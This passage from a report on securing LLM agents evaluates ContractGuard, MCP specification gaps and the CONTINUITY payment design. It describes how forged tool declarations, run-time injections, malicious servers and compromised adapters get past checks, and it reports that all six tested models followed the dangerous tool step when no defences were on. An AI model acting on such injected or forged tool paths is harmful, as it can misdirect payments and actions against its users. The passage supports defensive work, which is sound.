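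Six hosted models were also tested as the agent: GPT-OSS-120B, two of Amazon's Nova models (2 Lite and Premier) and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8). All six had the same results. With no layers, the forged shortcut worked in all 24 trials per model and the run-time attack in 88%. With all three layers, neither attack ever worked. Recent models resisted every injection in the AgentDojo tests described earlier, but none of these six held back, probably because here the gate itself offered the dangerous tool as the next step in the task.

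### What the zero covers

According to Iyer and Babu, ContractGuard reduces attack success "to zero against every modeled attack". For false declarations, this follows almost directly from the assumption about the trusted copy, because once the second layer is on, the gate in effect uses that copy and ignores what the registry supplies. If an attacker can change the copy, ContractGuard will enforce the attacker's version.

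The copy can also be wrong from the start. A signature shows who approved a contract, not whether it describes the tool correctly. If someone signed the false declaration for `check_invoice` and a developer later corrected it in the registry, ContractGuard would restore the false version.

The run-time check may come too late to prevent a tool's real effects. In the simulation, those effects are entries in the agent's record of the task, and ContractGuard can delete an entry before the gate uses it. A real tool may already have sent an email or moved money by then. `check_invoice` would still release the invoice for payment, and its output might not mention the change. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that irreversible actions need a control that acts beforehand, such as a dry run, a sandbox or a person's approval.

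The zero also doesn't cover wrong arguments to a tool the user has authorised, so the agent could still pay 48,000 dollars instead of 4,800. It doesn't cover harm from a chain of individually safe tools either.

ContractGuard rejected no honest tools in the simulation. The agent completed every ordinary task regardless of the number of layers, and the average number of tokens didn't change. But every honest contract in the simulation matched the trusted copy. In a real company, a developer might add a tool or change what one does, and ContractGuard would remove the new tool or restore the old contract until somebody approved the update. The simulation also didn't measure the time or labour that signing and checking would take.

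### What the Model Context Protocol requires

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's application fetches the list of tools and passes the model's calls to the server. Every tool has a name and an input schema. It may also have an output schema, which describes the data it returns, and annotations, which are claims about its behaviour. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

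| Rule | What makes it hold |
|---|---|
| Servers must validate all tool inputs | Code on the server, if its developer wrote the check |
| Servers must return structured results that match the output schema, if the tool has one | Convention, unless the server or the client checks |
| Clients should validate those results | Convention; a client that rejects bad results turns the schema into enforcement |
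| Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Convention; the client's developer decides whom to trust |
| Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Convention; enforcement in a client that blocks the call until the user agrees |

A "must" in a specification is an instruction to developers, much as a system prompt is an instruction to a model, and it has no effect on a server whose developer ignores it.

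Even a client that validates results may be vulnerable, because a result can contain both structured data and ordinary text. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python library, the text is for the model and the structured data is for the application. A malicious server can therefore return data that matches the schema along with text that contains an injection. The specification recommends repeating the data in the text but doesn't require the two to agree. Many servers return only text, including 18 of the 22 popular ones in *Structured Content vs Content*, an informal survey of server code.

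The annotation for a tool like `check_invoice` is `readOnlyHint`. If a server leaves it out, the client should assume the tool can change things, but if a trusted server sets it to true, the client may skip the confirmation. In a blog post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway", and that most clients treat installing a server as proof of trust. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee. For `check_invoice`, the company could give the tool a database account that can only read. The attempt to release the invoice would then fail, whatever the annotation said. If another company runs the server, the caller can limit only the data and credentials it sends there.

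A tool can also change after the client has approved it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to detect this, and servers don't sign their tool definitions. A client can store a hash of the approved definition and refuse the tool if the hash changes. This catches changes to the definition but not to the code behind it. Iyer and Babu suggest deploying ContractGuard by signing MCP definitions, but those definitions have no fields for the preconditions and authorisations that ContractGuard's gate needs, so someone would have to write them.

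The official libraries that most developers build on don't enforce the whole specification either. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 13 gaps in a version of the Python library and 19 in a version of the TypeScript one. For example, the Python library accepted 1001.0 for a setting that must be between 0 and 1. The official conformance tests reported no failures on the same versions, because they check a running server and don't inspect the library's data types. All 32 public servers that Sun and colleagues connected to accepted two malformed web addresses in the client's metadata.

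### What gets lost between two sound checks

A payment can go wrong even if every declaration is true and every check works. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a policy gateway that approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`. An adapter, a program that converts the request into the bank's format, has to replace this alias with an account number. A compromised adapter inserts the attacker's account number and signs the result. The last check before the payment passes because the signature is valid and the tool is on the permitted list. That check has no record of which account the alias stood for, so the money goes to the attacker.

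Zheng and Yang's design, also called CONTINUITY, requires evidence for every change to a protected field. A trusted directory signs a statement that the alias belongs to the account, and a verifier compares the statement with the values before and after the adapter. The final check then issues the payment only once and only in the approved form. The directory's records still have to be correct, because the verifier can't check whether the merchant owns the account.

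ContractGuard tested 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variants per fault, for 2,560 attacks in total.

| Checks in place | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks where values came from | 84.4% |
| Permit tied to the exact final action | 81.3% |
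| Policy gateway and final permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

CONTINUITY also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred for review all 200 tasks with an unapproved outside value. The simulation used no language model, and every attack began with the harmful action or change already in place. Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the defence, so the percentages depend on their choice of faults and don't estimate the risk to a real system. The results do show that a permit can fully protect the wrong action if the adapter changed the action before the permit was issued.

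Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, that each layer's guarantees must satisfy the next layer's assumptions. If three layers each hold in 99% of runs, all three hold in at least 97%, even if their failures are related. But that figure doesn't cover facts that no layer checks, such as who owns the account, and an attacker who finds such a gap can use it every time.

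MCP has a similar weak point in how it handles data that lasts beyond one call. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, and in its announcement Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers to have a tool return a handle instead, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary string, so a compromised model can send another customer's basket number. The specification therefore advises servers to check the caller's authorisation on every call.

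The handle also doesn't show who chose the items in the basket. A caller that uses labels like those in CaMeL or FIDES may label one item as coming from a stranger's email, but the server won't return that label with the basket unless its developer has added a way to store it. MCP's standard annotations on results cover the intended audience, priority and time of last change. A proposal from GitHub and OpenAI to add annotations for trust and sensitivity was still a draft in March 2026.
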